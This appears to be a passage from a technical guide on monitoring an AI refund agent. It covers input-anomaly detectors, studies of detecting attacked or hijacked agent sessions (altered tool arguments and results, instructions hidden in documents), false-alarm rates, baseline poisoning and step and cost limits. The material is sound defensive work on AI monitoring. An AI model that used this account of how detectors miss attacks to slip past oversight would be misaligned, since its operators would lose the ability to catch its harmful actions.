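The Novak refund followed the usual route, so the only evidence of the mistake was in the data passing through the run. An operator therefore has to watch inputs as well as routes. An input anomaly is an input that differs markedly from past inputs of the same kind. Text enters a refund run at four places, and each needs its own baseline because text that is ordinary at one place can be very odd at another.

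| Where text enters | Ordinary input | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| User request | A few sentences about a faulty product | A 4,000-word message, mostly computer code |
| Retrieved document | A paragraph of the returns policy | A policy paragraph that gives orders to the agent |
| Tool argument | An order number and an amount under €200 | A refund of €6,000 for a lamp |
| Tool result | One order with an account number | Forty orders, or an order without an account number |

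The model writes the tool arguments, which are inputs to the payment service or the database. They are worth checking because they are the last text the operator can inspect before the action. Tool results are also worth checking because they can contain text from outsiders. For example, a note that a customer typed into an order form last month can come back from the order database and go straight into the model's prompt.

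### Unusual, out-of-scope and hostile inputs

A message to a shop's refund agent can be unusual, out of scope or hostile, and being one doesn't imply being the others. If a customer wants to return the only harp the shop has ever sold, her request is unusual, but refunding her is the agent's job. A customer's question about whether he can deduct his lamp from his taxes is out of scope, but it may not be unusual if customers ask every spring. If a customer receives his kettle in perfect order and politely writes that the box was empty, his message is hostile because he is trying to get a refund he isn't owed, yet it reads like hundreds of honest complaints.

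A detector of unusual inputs would flag the harp and probably miss the kettle. *Trust The Typical* (2026), which scores prompts by their distance from typical safe ones, holds that adversarial prompts are by definition outside the normal distribution because they must deviate from natural language. This is plausible for prompts that use strange formatting or elaborate role-play to get around a model's safety training. It doesn't hold for a lie about a kettle, and it may not hold for an instruction hidden in a document, which can also be a plain, well-written sentence.

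### Checks on type, range and caller role

The easiest checks need no baseline. A type check tests whether an input has the right form, for example whether an order number has five digits. It can also reject field names that the tool doesn't recognise. A type check would have stopped the Novak look-up before it returned the wrong order.

A range check tests whether a value is plausible. A fixed €200 limit on refunds is easy to write, but it allows a €150 refund for a €60 lamp. It is better to compare the refund with what the customer paid for that order, though the software then has to look up the payment in the order database instead of trusting the number in the model's prompt.

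Role checks catch requests that look normal. When Dana, whose limit is €100, asks for a €400 refund, her message may be identical to one from a team leader with a higher limit. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, treats authorisation as a property of identity and policy that a detector cannot infer from behaviour alone. Its tests include an agent and a "behavioural twin" that run the same script with the same pattern of connections and differ only in the remote service they contact. A detector that ignores the identity of that service has to flag both or neither, just as a detector that ignores Dana's role has to treat her request and an identical one from the team leader the same way.

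### Distance from past inputs

Customers' messages have no fixed form, so the shop has to compare their meaning. The software converts each past message into an embedding and scores a new message by its average distance from the *k* most similar past ones:

*s*(*x*) = (1/*k*) · Σ ‖ψ(*x*ⱼ) − ψ(*x*)‖

Here ψ(*x*) is the embedding of the new message, and the sum runs over its *k* nearest neighbours *x*ⱼ. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (Bershtman and Cohen, 2026) counts this long-established method among the best anomaly detectors for tabular data, provided the data are clean. With *k* = 5, a complaint about a broken lamp has five close neighbours and scores low, while the harp message has none and scores high. The method suits refund messages because they fall into clusters such as broken goods, late parcels and wrong sizes. The average of all messages would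 lie between these clusters, where there are hardly any real messages.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measures distance from the mean μ of a class of past inputs and adjusts for how much those inputs vary:

*d*(*x*) = √((*f*(*x*) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − μ))

Here *f*(*x*) is the embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely past inputs spread in each direction. If the embedding were a single number, *d* would be the number of standard deviations from the mean. The system calculates one distance from safe inputs and another from unsafe ones, and flags an input as unfamiliar if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. A well-known kind of attack is close to the unsafe examples, so it isn't flagged as unfamiliar and a separate classifier has to catch it.

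The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a simple measure, cosine distance between language-model embeddings, is highly effective at identifying text from outside the training distribution. But that task mostly involves text that really differs from the training data, so the result doesn't apply to near-identical order records such as those of the two Novaks.

### Zavrak's study of tool-call traffic

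Reading the content of tool calls exposes private data, so an operator needs to know how much it improves detection compared with recording only which tools the agent used. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors with and without access to that content, using sessions from agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to outside software. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker altered the arguments sent to a tool, the tool's response, or both.

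Zavrak's main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The metadata detectors received the name of each tool, the length of its response and a numerical fingerprint of its arguments. The best of them reached an AUROC of about 0.64. The content detectors received embeddings of the arguments and responses, and all four neural networks exceeded 0.89. The one network that didn't use the links between calls in a session reached 0.896, and the best of the three that did reached only 0.917, so most of the useful information was in the text.

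Tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many simple decision trees, did better still. Zavrak pooled the embeddings of each session by taking their averages and maximums, and XGBoost, a tree ensemble, reached an AUROC of 0.975 on the pooled embeddings. It caught 93% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7% of normal ones. A random forest, another tree ensemble, had almost the same AUROC (0.974) but wrongly flagged 19%. AUROC summarises the ranking over all possible thresholds, so an operator can't work out from it how many false alarms to expect at the threshold in use.

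These results come from tasks absent from the training data. When Zavrak instead split the sessions at random, so that the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, the metadata detector's AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898, evidently because the detector had learned which tools go with which task. The content detector's AUROC rose from 0.891 to 0.992. The shop's agent repeats the same few tasks every day, but the shop probably doesn't have labelled attacks on each of them, so the lower figures are the better guide.

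Performance also depended on what the attacker had altered. In one test, a content detector caught 87% of sessions with altered arguments and responses, but only 37% of the 57 sessions with only altered arguments. Replacing one file path or identifier with another hardly changes an embedding, which is further evidence that a hostile input needn't look unusual. On a second dataset, ATBench, which has shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the two tree ensembles reached only 0.76 and 0.78 and wrongly flagged 27% and 21% of normal sessions.

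A detector could also score well by recognising one model's style, because all the attacked sessions came from glm-4-flash, while the normal ones came from eight models. Zavrak tested whether metadata could identify glm-4-flash among the normal sessions and obtained an AUROC of 0.41, worse than guessing. But the high scores come from content, where differences in style would show, and Zavrak acknowledges that the metadata test doesn't rule out this explanation. The dataset has too few normal glm-4-flash sessions to compare attacked and normal sessions from that model alone.

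The confound therefore remains, though style can't fully explain the results. If the detector had relied only on the model's style, it would have caught the sessions with altered arguments as easily as the others, since glm-4-flash produced them all.

Detectors often learn such shortcuts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts from 18 datasets. The classifiers' area under the curve was 8 to 16.5 points lower when the test prompts came from a dataset not used in training, and a separate classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained five detectors on one public collection of agent sessions and tested them on another. All five scored close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, although one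 design reached 0.996 when trained and tested within the second collection. A shop that buys a trained detector should test it on its own logs before relying on the advertised score.

Zavrak's detector evaluates only finished sessions, so it suits an audit the next morning but is too late to stop a fraudulent refund. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) raises alarms during a run with CUSUM, a classical method for detecting change. At each step, the software adds the step's surprise score to a running total and subtracts an allowance for ordinary surprise, never letting the total fall below zero. With an allowance of 1, three successive steps with scores of 2, 2.5 and 3 bring the total from zero to 4.5. A single step with a score of 3 among ordinary ones brings it only to 2, and it soon falls back. The method can therefore detect a series of unusual steps even if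 none of them would stand out alone.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the shop grows to 10,000 runs a day, of which 10 are bad. A detector catches 90% of bad runs and flags 2% of normal runs (its false-positive rate). Each day it raises 9 true alarms and about 200 false ones from the 9,990 normal runs. Its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 9/209, or about 4%.

In general, if π is the share of runs that are bad, *r* the share of bad runs the detector catches and *f* its false-positive rate:

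precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

People tend to overlook π, the base rate. Stefan Axelsson warned intrusion-detection researchers of this in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still does not clearly know how low the false-alarm rate needs to be. At the shop's base rate of 0.1%, the false-positive rate must be as low as about 0.1% for half the alarms to be true, even with a perfect catch rate.

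Published tests rarely show the problem because they contain many bad runs. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of agent detectors, including Zavrak's and those of Trajectory Guard, TraceAegis and TrajAD. In test sets with both normal and bad sessions, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. At the shop's base rate, Zavrak's XGBoost detector would raise about 9 true alarms and 710 false ones a day, a precision of 1.3%.

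Abbasi and colleagues calculated how the precision of their own detectors falls as attacks become rarer. One detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacked and 0.4% when 0.1% were. Precision also depended on the harmless sessions. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of those designed to resemble attacks. At the 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. A shop with many wholesale customers, whose returns look strange but are legitimate, should therefore expect more false alarms than a shop that runs the same software but has few such customers.

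False alarms remain a problem even with a strong language model. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for checking whether each action serves the user's request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% of hijacked sessions and 4% of normal ones in one collection, which gives a precision of 32% at a 2% attack rate. In the other collection, it flagged 31% of harmless sessions, and precision fell to 5%.

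An operator should always compare precision with the base rate. In *StepShield* (2026), 8.1% of the test runs were bad. A rule-based detector caught 86% of them but also flagged 78% of normal runs, so its precision was 8.9%, hardly better than picking runs at random. A language-model judge with a false-positive rate of 5.6% had a precision of 60%. *StepShield* calls the 8.1% base rate realistic, but at the shop's lower base rate the same judge would have a precision below 2%.

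### Thresholds, severity and a second check

The shop can reduce false alarms by raising the score a run needs before the detector flags it, or by passing flagged runs through another check. The table uses invented performance figures to show how its 10,000 daily runs might fare.

| Setting | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Bad runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of bad runs, flags 2% of normal ones | 9 | 200 | 4% | 1 |
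| Higher threshold: catches 60%, flags 0.1% | 6 | 10 | 38% | 4 |
| Original threshold, then an independent check that passes on 90% of bad runs and 5% of normal ones | 8 | 10 | 45% | 2 |
| The same, but the check repeats half of the detector's false alarms | 8 | 105 | 7% | 2 |

The shop can set the alarm threshold by scoring a set of confirmed normal runs. For a 2% false-positive rate, it chooses the score that only 2% of those runs exceed. For a 0.1% rate, only one run in a set of 1,000 would score above the threshold, so one odd customer would determine where the threshold falls. Strict thresholds therefore require many thousands of confirmed normal runs.

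The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a security analyst's time, whereas an automatic notice interrupts somebody who did nothing wrong. The shop could use a low threshold for adding a run to a list that somebody reads later and a much higher one for holding a customer's money.

**Severity.** Treating all alarms alike wastes reviewers' time on small mistakes. Suppose a review costs the shop €4 in staff time and recovers the money if the refund was wrong. If a flagged run has a 4.3% chance of being bad, reviewing a €60 refund saves €2.58 on average, less than the review costs, while reviewing a €900 refund saves €38.70. The shop should therefore review the large refund and could let the small one through, unless it suspects that somebody is making many small fraudulent claims. Weighting alarms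 by the money at stake helps the shop choose which ones to review, but it doesn't make the detector more precise. How many alarms the shop can review depends on its reviewers' workload.

Large operators grade alarms in a similar way. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none triggered the highest-severity alert. OpenAI says the monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is some evidence that the monitor misses little, though employees can report only what they notice.

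**A second check.** A check that uses different evidence can improve precision dramatically. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the calculation in terms of likelihood ratios. A check's likelihood ratio is the share of bad runs it flags divided by the share of normal runs it flags, which is 0.90/0.02 = 45 for the shop's detector and 0.90/0.05 = 18 for the second check. If their errors are independent, the ratios multiply:

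odds that a flagged run is bad = (10/9,990) × 45 × 18 ≈ 0.81

Odds of 0.81 correspond to the 45% in the table. Making the checks independent is difficult. Two checks by the same model with different prompts tend to fail on the same inputs, and if the second check always repeats the first one's mistakes, it adds only delay. A model that flags a wholesale return as suspicious will probably flag it again. Comparing the claimant's account with the account on the order is a better second check, because it uses a fact that can show the model was wrong.

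*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes such an arrangement at Uber, where it processes more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. One language model cheaply screens every session and passes anything doubtful to a second model, which investigates with access to the tools' source code, known attack methods and company policy. On the team's own benchmark of 302 tasks, the system caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms. The screening stage had discarded some attacks that the second model could have caught. Without screening, the system caught about 80% of attacks instead of 67%, but it raised two false alarms and cost 29% more.

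In production, Uber's analysts labelled 34% of the alerts true, 17% true but not malicious, and 49% false. Most of the harmless true alerts came from the company's own security testers. Precision is 51% if the harmless true alerts count as correct and 34% if they don't. The 49% is a share of alerts, so it differs from a false-positive rate, which is the share of normal runs wrongly flagged. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) warns against comparing the two. The perfect benchmark score is compatible with the production figures, because a system that wrongly flags 0.1% of normal sessions would probably raise no false alarms in the benchmark's 260 harmless tasks but about ten a day at Uber's volume.

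A simple rule can be very precise when the pattern is known. Li and colleagues also scan prompts for passwords and access keys, using a text pattern and a test for randomness. The scan flagged 212 strings as credentials, and 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%. The shop could catch card numbers in messages the same way, but a text pattern can't tell whether a story about an empty box is false.

### A detector that cleared no normal run

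Zavrak mentions an earlier detector with a false-positive rate of 66.7%, a figure from Del Rosario's *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026). Del Rosario wanted to catch attacks that consist of individually harmless steps. Zavrak's comparison table lists the detector as a tree-based classifier, but Del Rosario fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters on 80,851 examples, including 35,026 artificial traces in OpenTelemetry's format.

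The model did fairly well on 70 multiple-choice security questions, answering 74% correctly. Del Rosario then gave it 30 traces, half of them malicious, and asked it to label each one benign, suspicious or malicious. It labeled 10 of the 15 benign traces malicious, which gives the 66.7% false-positive rate, and the other 5 suspicious. It labeled 9 of the malicious traces malicious and 6 suspicious. Because it never answered "benign", an operator who investigated every trace it flagged would have investigated all 30. With only 15 benign traces, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 90%, but even the lower end would give the shop 4,000 false alarms a day.

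The mistakes matter for ordinary business agents. The model classified a routine reporting task (querying the database, making a PDF and e-mailing it) as data theft. A refund agent also reads customer records and then sends an e-mail, so the model would probably misclassify its work too.

Del Rosario blames the training data, which he estimates were 90% attack-focused. That estimate looks too high, since his own list includes 14,928 examples, or 18%, about the general quality of answers. But ordinary workflows were scarce, and the model may well have learned that any sequence of several steps is an attack. Del Rosario also tried a new prompt that explained that most workflows are harmless and gave an example of a harmless one. None of the results changed, which suggests that the problem is in the trained model rather than the instructions. To show that the data caused the problem, he would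 need to retrain the model on a balanced set, which he proposes but hasn't done.

### When normal changes

A baseline goes out of date as the agent and its inputs change. A new model may check the policy before it finds the order, and a new prompt may make the agent ask for photos more often. When the shop starts selling garden furniture in spring, customers write about rust and missing bolts. This change in what is normal is called drift. If drift raised the detector's false-positive rate from 2% to 10%, the shop would have about 1,000 false alarms a day, and precision would fall below 1%.

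Some changes in the business don't cause drift. The shop may receive five times as many returns after Christmas, but if the messages resemble those of other months, their distance scores stay the same and the number of alarms rises only because there are more runs. Adding a single new product can change the scores more than the January rush does.

To test how detectors handle unfamiliar tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names from detectors that had learned them. Hiding every name raised one detector's false-positive rate from 19% to 66% and another's from 4.5% to 74%. Once about half the tool calls involved unfamiliar names, a detector that used tool names did no better than one that ignored them. Training with some names randomly hidden prevented most of the decline in performance, so a team that expects to add tools should ask whether its detector was trained this way.

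Raising the threshold can bring the number of alarms back to normal, but it can't restore a detector's ability to tell good runs from bad ones. Abbasi and colleagues tried this on new domains with 200 unlabelled sessions. One detector's false-positive rate fell to between 22% and 31%, still above its original 19%. Another detector then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks.

It's better to keep a separate baseline for each version of the agent, which the shop can do because its log records the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy. But too many baselines would leave each with little data, since four versions each of the model, the prompt and the tools make 64 combinations. Before a release, the shop can run the new version on a few hundred stored claims in a test system and compare its scores with the old version's. If the scores are similar, the shop can keep the old baseline. Otherwise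 it needs a new one, and until it has enough runs, it should rely more on the payment ledger and on type, range and role checks, which don't depend on past behaviour.

The detector also has versions. If the shop changes its embedding model, it has to recalculate every stored embedding, because distances between embeddings from different models are meaningless. Li and colleagues keep the versions of their detector's models and prompts fixed, and rerun their benchmarks before changing either.

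### Learning from a baseline that contains bad runs

Re-fitting means recalculating the baseline and thresholds from recent runs. This keeps up with drift, but it can also cause the detector to treat mistakes as normal. Suppose the order database has ignored the misspelled field in forty runs before anyone reports the problem. The new baseline includes all forty, so the forty-first run has many close neighbours and gets a low anomaly score.

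Bershtman and Cohen measured this effect on 47 public datasets of ordinary tabular data by comparing detectors whose baseline contained only normal records with detectors whose baseline also contained unmarked anomalies. The nearest-neighbour method's AUROC, where 100 is perfect, fell from 85.1 to 73.9. Local outlier factor, which compares the density of records around a given record with the density around its neighbours, fell from 82.9 to 65.4. Isolation forest, which scores a record by how few random cuts separate it from the rest, fell only from 79.6 to 76.4. The best method on clean data was therefore not the best on contaminated data, and operators seldom know whether their own data is clean.

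They propose giving less weight to past records that are far from their neighbours. Each record *i* gets a trust weight *w*ᵢ = exp(−λ*a*ᵢ), where *a*ᵢ measures how isolated the record is and λ sets how strong the correction is. The software divides any distance to that record by its weight, so a new record next to an isolated old one still looks unusual. Their method scored 79.7 on contaminated baselines when it used this correction and a pretrained model's representation of the data. The correction assumes that bad records are isolated. It would help against a single odd fraud, but the forty misdirected refunds would all keep their full weight because they resemble one another.

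Somebody may also deliberately contaminate the baseline. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) warns that attack samples among the supposedly normal training data can weaken the boundary between normal and abnormal. A detector can then do well in tests on clean data and still be unreliable in use. The shop is most exposed if the software automatically adds every unflagged run to the baseline, because anyone who can send messages to the agent can then influence what counts as normal.

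The shop should add a run to the baseline only after checking its outcome against the systems of record. Some mistakes will pass this check and surface only when a customer complains, which customers have ninety days to do. If the shop waited that long to add runs, its winter baseline would still describe autumn. A reasonable compromise is to add checked runs at once, record which runs went into each baseline, and refit it without any that later prove bad.

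Frequent re-fitting can also hide gradual changes. Suppose the share of refunds without a policy check starts at 0.5% and grows by a tenth every week. After half a year it is about 6%, twelve times as high, though no week looked very different from the one before. A shop that compares each week only with the last would miss the increase. The shop should also keep an old, carefully examined baseline and have somebody explain any large difference between it and the current one.

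## Choosing step, time and cost limits

A detector compares a run with past runs, and many of its alarms are false. A limit is cruder but needs no comparison. The operator sets the maximum steps, time or cost in advance, and the software acts when a run reaches it, whether or not the run looks unusual. An agent that keeps searching the returns policy will reach a limit of 25 steps even if nobody has foreseen that fault. Choosing a limit is hard because it must be low enough to save a useful amount without ending runs that would have succeeded.

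### Types of limit

The shop can limit steps, time, tokens or spending per call, run, user or day. The values below are invented.

| | One call | One run | One user per day | All users per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 3 tool calls per model call | 25 steps | 75 steps | 150,000 steps |
| Time | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 100 hours |
| Tokens | 100,000 input, 2,000 output | 1 million | 3 million | 1.5 billion |
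| Money | €0.25 | €0.50 | €1.50 | €1,000 |

Each step contains one model call, so the first cell limits how many tool calls that model call may request. Money here means what the shop pays to run the agent. The agent's permissions determine how much it may refund to a customer.

Any of these limits can be soft, triggering a warning or a slowdown, or hard, stopping further work. The shop might warn the agent at step 15 and stop it after step 25. If the agent has just paid a customer when it gets the warning, it still has steps left to send the e-mail.

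No single limit is enough. Suppose a customer attaches an exported chat history of 400,000 tokens. The agent handles the claim in its usual five steps, far below the step limit, but sends about 2 million input tokens because every call includes the attachment. A token limit on each call would have blocked the first one.

If a payment service accepts a request and never replies, the run could hang all night. Waiting adds no steps, uses no tokens and costs nothing, so only a time limit would end the run.

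Limits on single runs also fail to stop large numbers of cheap runs. If a script sends 20,000 messages from one account and each run costs 3 cents, the shop pays €600. A limit per user stops this. If the script uses 2,000 accounts, only the daily limit for all users can stop it, and that limit shuts out honest customers too. The shop should set a soft daily limit well below the hard one, so that somebody can look for the cause before customers are shut out.

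A limit can be useful even if runs almost never reach it. *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, allows 30 steps and $1 for each round of editing and shows the agent how much of each it has used. Some models often run out of steps, but hardly any reach the cost limit. The cost limit is partly meant to discourage agents from loading whole files into the prompt, which a step limit alone would allow.

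### Why steps are a poor measure of cost

Because each model call resends the history, call number *k* sends *a* + (*k* − 1)*b* tokens, where *a* is the length of the first prompt and *b* is what each step adds. Adding up *n* calls gives the formula used earlier:

input tokens = *n·a* + *b·n*(*n* − 1)/2

Suppose the shop gives the refund agent more tools and longer instructions, so that *a* is now 5,000 and *b* is 2,000. Ten steps use 140,000 input tokens and fifty steps use 2.7 million, which is 19 times as many for five times the steps. The fiftieth call alone sends 103,000 tokens, more than the first eight calls together.

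**Caching** makes the increase less steep. Under ideal caching, the shop pays the full price for each token once and a fraction *c* of that price whenever a later call resends it. The input then costs as much as this number of full-price tokens:

*a* + *b*(*n* − 1) + *c* × (all other input tokens)

With *c* = 0.1, ten steps cost as much as 35,000 full-price tokens, and fifty steps cost as much as 363,000, about ten times more.

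*TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) recalculated the cost of 600 published runs by coding agents. If caching was near ideal, 98.6% of the input tokens came from the cache, and ignoring the cache discount overstated the cost about sevenfold. Cost grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 1.23, so a run with twice as many steps cost about 2.3 times as much.

They also found that the number of steps explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, while the average size of the tools' replies explained 4%. Steps therefore predict cost rather well among similar runs, partly because the cost of a run is a sum over its steps. But the tools' replies were mostly small, with medians below 300 tokens, and the dataset excluded runs that had hit their step limit. A shop whose customers attach long documents can't rely on the same relationship, so it needs a cost limit as well as a step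 limit.

The cache discount isn't guaranteed either. Kumar and Pandey's sevenfold difference shrinks to 2.4 times if caching is only 75% efficient. Providers keep cached text for a limited time, so a claim that waits overnight for a manager's approval will probably resume at the full price.

**Trimming the history** means removing or summarising old messages and tool results before the next call. If the program caps the prompt at 25,000 tokens, fifty steps use 1.14 million input tokens instead of 2.7 million. But a cache covers only the part of the prompt before the first change. If the program trims at every step and only the 5,000 tokens of instructions stay cached, the input costs as much as about 840,000 full-price tokens, more than twice the cost of leaving the history untrimmed and cached. Trimming rarely and in large pieces avoids most of this extra cost.

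In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that ending coding agents' runs early saved 21.8% of the cost when cached tokens were priced at a tenth of the full price. Combining this with trimming saved only 3.5%, because the runs ended before the trimming had saved as much as it cost. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* warns that a shortened tool reply may also omit something the agent needs and lead to further calls.

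### How much the cost of one task varies

To set a cost limit, the shop has to know how much the cost of a normal claim varies. Two studies of coding agents seem to disagree about this.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with tests that check the solutions. One run could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task, but on average the most expensive of the four runs cost only about twice as much as the cheapest.

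When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, accuracy peaked at an intermediate cost and did not improve beyond that. In the more expensive runs, the agents more often viewed and edited the same files again.

The models also predicted their own token use poorly. Although they could inspect the code first, the correlation between estimated and actual tokens was at most 0.39 (1 would be perfect), and every model tended to estimate too low. Two of the older models spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task. Operators therefore shouldn't base a limit on the agent's own estimate.

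*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) found far more regular costs. Smékal ran one model, Kimi K3, on five tasks from the same collection. He described each task in twelve ways, used three levels of thinking effort and repeated every combination 15 times, for a total of 2,700 runs. The costs of repeated runs of the same combination typically differed by a factor of 1.34. Reducing a full description to a short user story raised the average cost by 29.7%, but no description changed how much costs varied between repeated runs.

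Smékal also predicted costs. He used four tasks to learn which descriptions and effort levels were relatively expensive, then ran the fifth task once, for 11 cents, to find its general price level. The median error for the other combinations of description and effort level was 36%, compared with 161% without that run. Multiplying the predictions by 1.9 made them high enough to cover the true cost of 90% of the combinations.

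The two sets of figures are compatible because they measure different things. Smékal's 1.34 is a geometric standard deviation. If the logarithms of the costs are normally distributed, about two thirds of runs cost between the typical amount divided by 1.34 and that amount times 1.34. With that much variation, the most expensive of four runs would usually cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which is close to the average that Bai and colleagues found.

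Bai and colleagues' factor of 30 is the largest among 4,000 pairs of model and task. A typical variation of 1.34 would almost never produce a factor that large, so some pairs must be much less predictable than Smékal's. His model solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, but Bai and colleagues' collection included 100 tasks that all eight models failed. They suggest that models often keep exploring because they don't recognise when they can't solve a task.

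The studies also differed in how they predicted costs. Bai and colleagues asked models to guess, whereas Smékal based his predictions on a measured run. Without that measurement, his predictions had a correlation of only 0.08 with the actual costs. The shop has already measured thousands of refunds, so it is well placed to predict theirs. If their costs vary as much as Smékal's did, only about one normal run in a hundred will cost more than twice the median for its type of claim. A limit somewhat above that level would stop the runaway runs and very few normal ones.

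### Setting a limit from past runs

The shop should first group its runs by type of claim, since returning forty products takes more steps than handling a claim for one broken lamp. Within each group, it should take the runs that the payment ledger confirms as successful and find the number of steps within which, say, 99% of them finished. A cap at this 99th percentile would have stopped the other 1% before they finished. Like a strict alarm threshold, a high percentile is unreliable when estimated from few runs, so a rare type of claim needs a higher cap.

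The log is misleading if an earlier cap ended some runs. With a cap of 25, no successful run in the log can have more than 25 steps. When a run reaches the cap, the shop knows that the run needed more than 25 steps, but not how many more or whether it would have succeeded. Statisticians call such an incomplete observation right-censored.

Leaving these runs out makes the cap shrink over time. Suppose the shop sets its cap at the 95th percentile of successful runs and recalculates it every month from the latest log. Each new cap cuts off the longest 5% of the runs that still succeed under the previous one. After twelve recalculations, only about 54% of the runs that succeeded at the start would still finish within the cap, even though neither the claims nor the agent had changed.

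Counting interrupted runs as failures can be just as wrong. Smékal first set a limit of 60 steps, which 112 runs reached. When he repeated those runs with a 120-step limit, 108 completed successfully. The lower limit had mostly affected tasks with sparse descriptions, so keeping it would have distorted his comparison. *SWE-smith* (2025) likewise warns that an agent's average cost and step count can depend strongly on the limits set for its runs.

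*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) avoids both mistakes by estimating, for every budget, the probabilities that the model has finished correctly, finished incorrectly or not finished. The paper tests the method on mathematics questions, but the same three outcomes apply to refunds. Suppose that after five steps, 600 of 1,000 runs have ended correctly, 6 have ended wrongly and 394 are still going. A five-step cap would complete only 60% of the claims correctly, which is easy to miss when looking only at the finished runs, 99% of which are correct.

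If runs had different caps, the shop can estimate when runs end with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to agents' steps. At each step, the estimate uses only the runs still under observation, so a run capped at 25 steps contributes no information after step 25. The method doesn't distinguish correct endings from incorrect ones, so the shop still has to count those separately.

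This works only if the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to how it would have ended. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) accepts runs that reached a step budget fixed in advance, but excludes runs that stopped because the agent's output had the wrong format. The shop should also exclude runs that a clerk ended because they looked hopeless. Otherwise it would assume that those runs had the same chance of success as the ones the clerk left alone.

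A lower cap is easy to test on existing logs. If the agent doesn't know about the cap, it behaves the same way until the cap takes effect, so the shop can cut recorded runs at step 20 and count what it would have lost and saved. Comparing both versions of the same run also removes much of the random variation. In one of Yang, Xue and colleagues' comparisons, detecting a two-percentage-point change in the success rate took 56 tasks with this method and nearly 1,200 with separate runs. To test a higher cap, the shop has to let some runs continue past the current one, because the logs don't record what would have happened next.

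### Lost successes and saved costs

Suppose the shop raises its cap from 25 steps to 60 for 1,000 refund runs and raises the token and money limits to match. Of these runs, 980 finish by step 25. The other 20 continue to step 60, and only 2 of them end correctly. The table shows the results of the two formulas above at €2 per million full-price input tokens.

| | 60 steps | 25 steps | Saved on 20 runs |
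|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per run | 3.84 million | 0.725 million | 62 million |
| Cost per run without caching | €7.68 | €1.45 | €125 |
| Cost per run with ideal caching | €0.99 | €0.24 | €15 |

A cap at 25 would therefore save about 62 million tokens and lose two correct refunds. For each lost refund, the shop saves about €62 without caching, but only €7.50 with it. The cap is worthwhile either way if a clerk can settle such a claim for €4, but only without caching if the claim takes an hour and costs €30. The number of tokens saved is the same with or without caching, so it isn't enough to decide whether the cap is worthwhile.

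The comparison leaves out the other 18 runs. If some of them end by paying the wrong customer, the cap also prevents those losses. With only two successes in 20 runs, the true success rate after step 25 could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%, so the shop should collect more long runs before it makes the cap final.

Evidence from real agents is mixed. In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2025) tested step caps on 100 programming tasks with three models from 2025. They set each cap at the 75th percentile of the steps the model had used without a cap, and reminded the agent at every step how many it had left. To estimate the effect of a cap without reminders, they took the uncapped runs and counted every success that had exceeded the cap as a failure.

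| Model | Solved without a cap | Solved with cap and reminders | Solved with cap, no reminders | Cost saved with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75 | 71 | 63 | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 | 65 | 54 | 68% |
| GPT 4.1 | 62 | 57 | 54 | 38% |

Gao and Peng call this cap a "sweet spot", but its results depend heavily on the reminders. Yang, Xue and colleagues applied a cap at the same percentile to recorded runs of a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, without reminders. The cap cut costs by 13% to 21% and lowered the success rate by 8 to 16 percentage points, roughly matching the column without reminders. Gao and Peng also calculated costs without a cache discount, so an operator with good caching should expect smaller savings. Tighter caps lowered the success rate further, even with reminders. With a cap at the 25th percentile, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 26 tasks.

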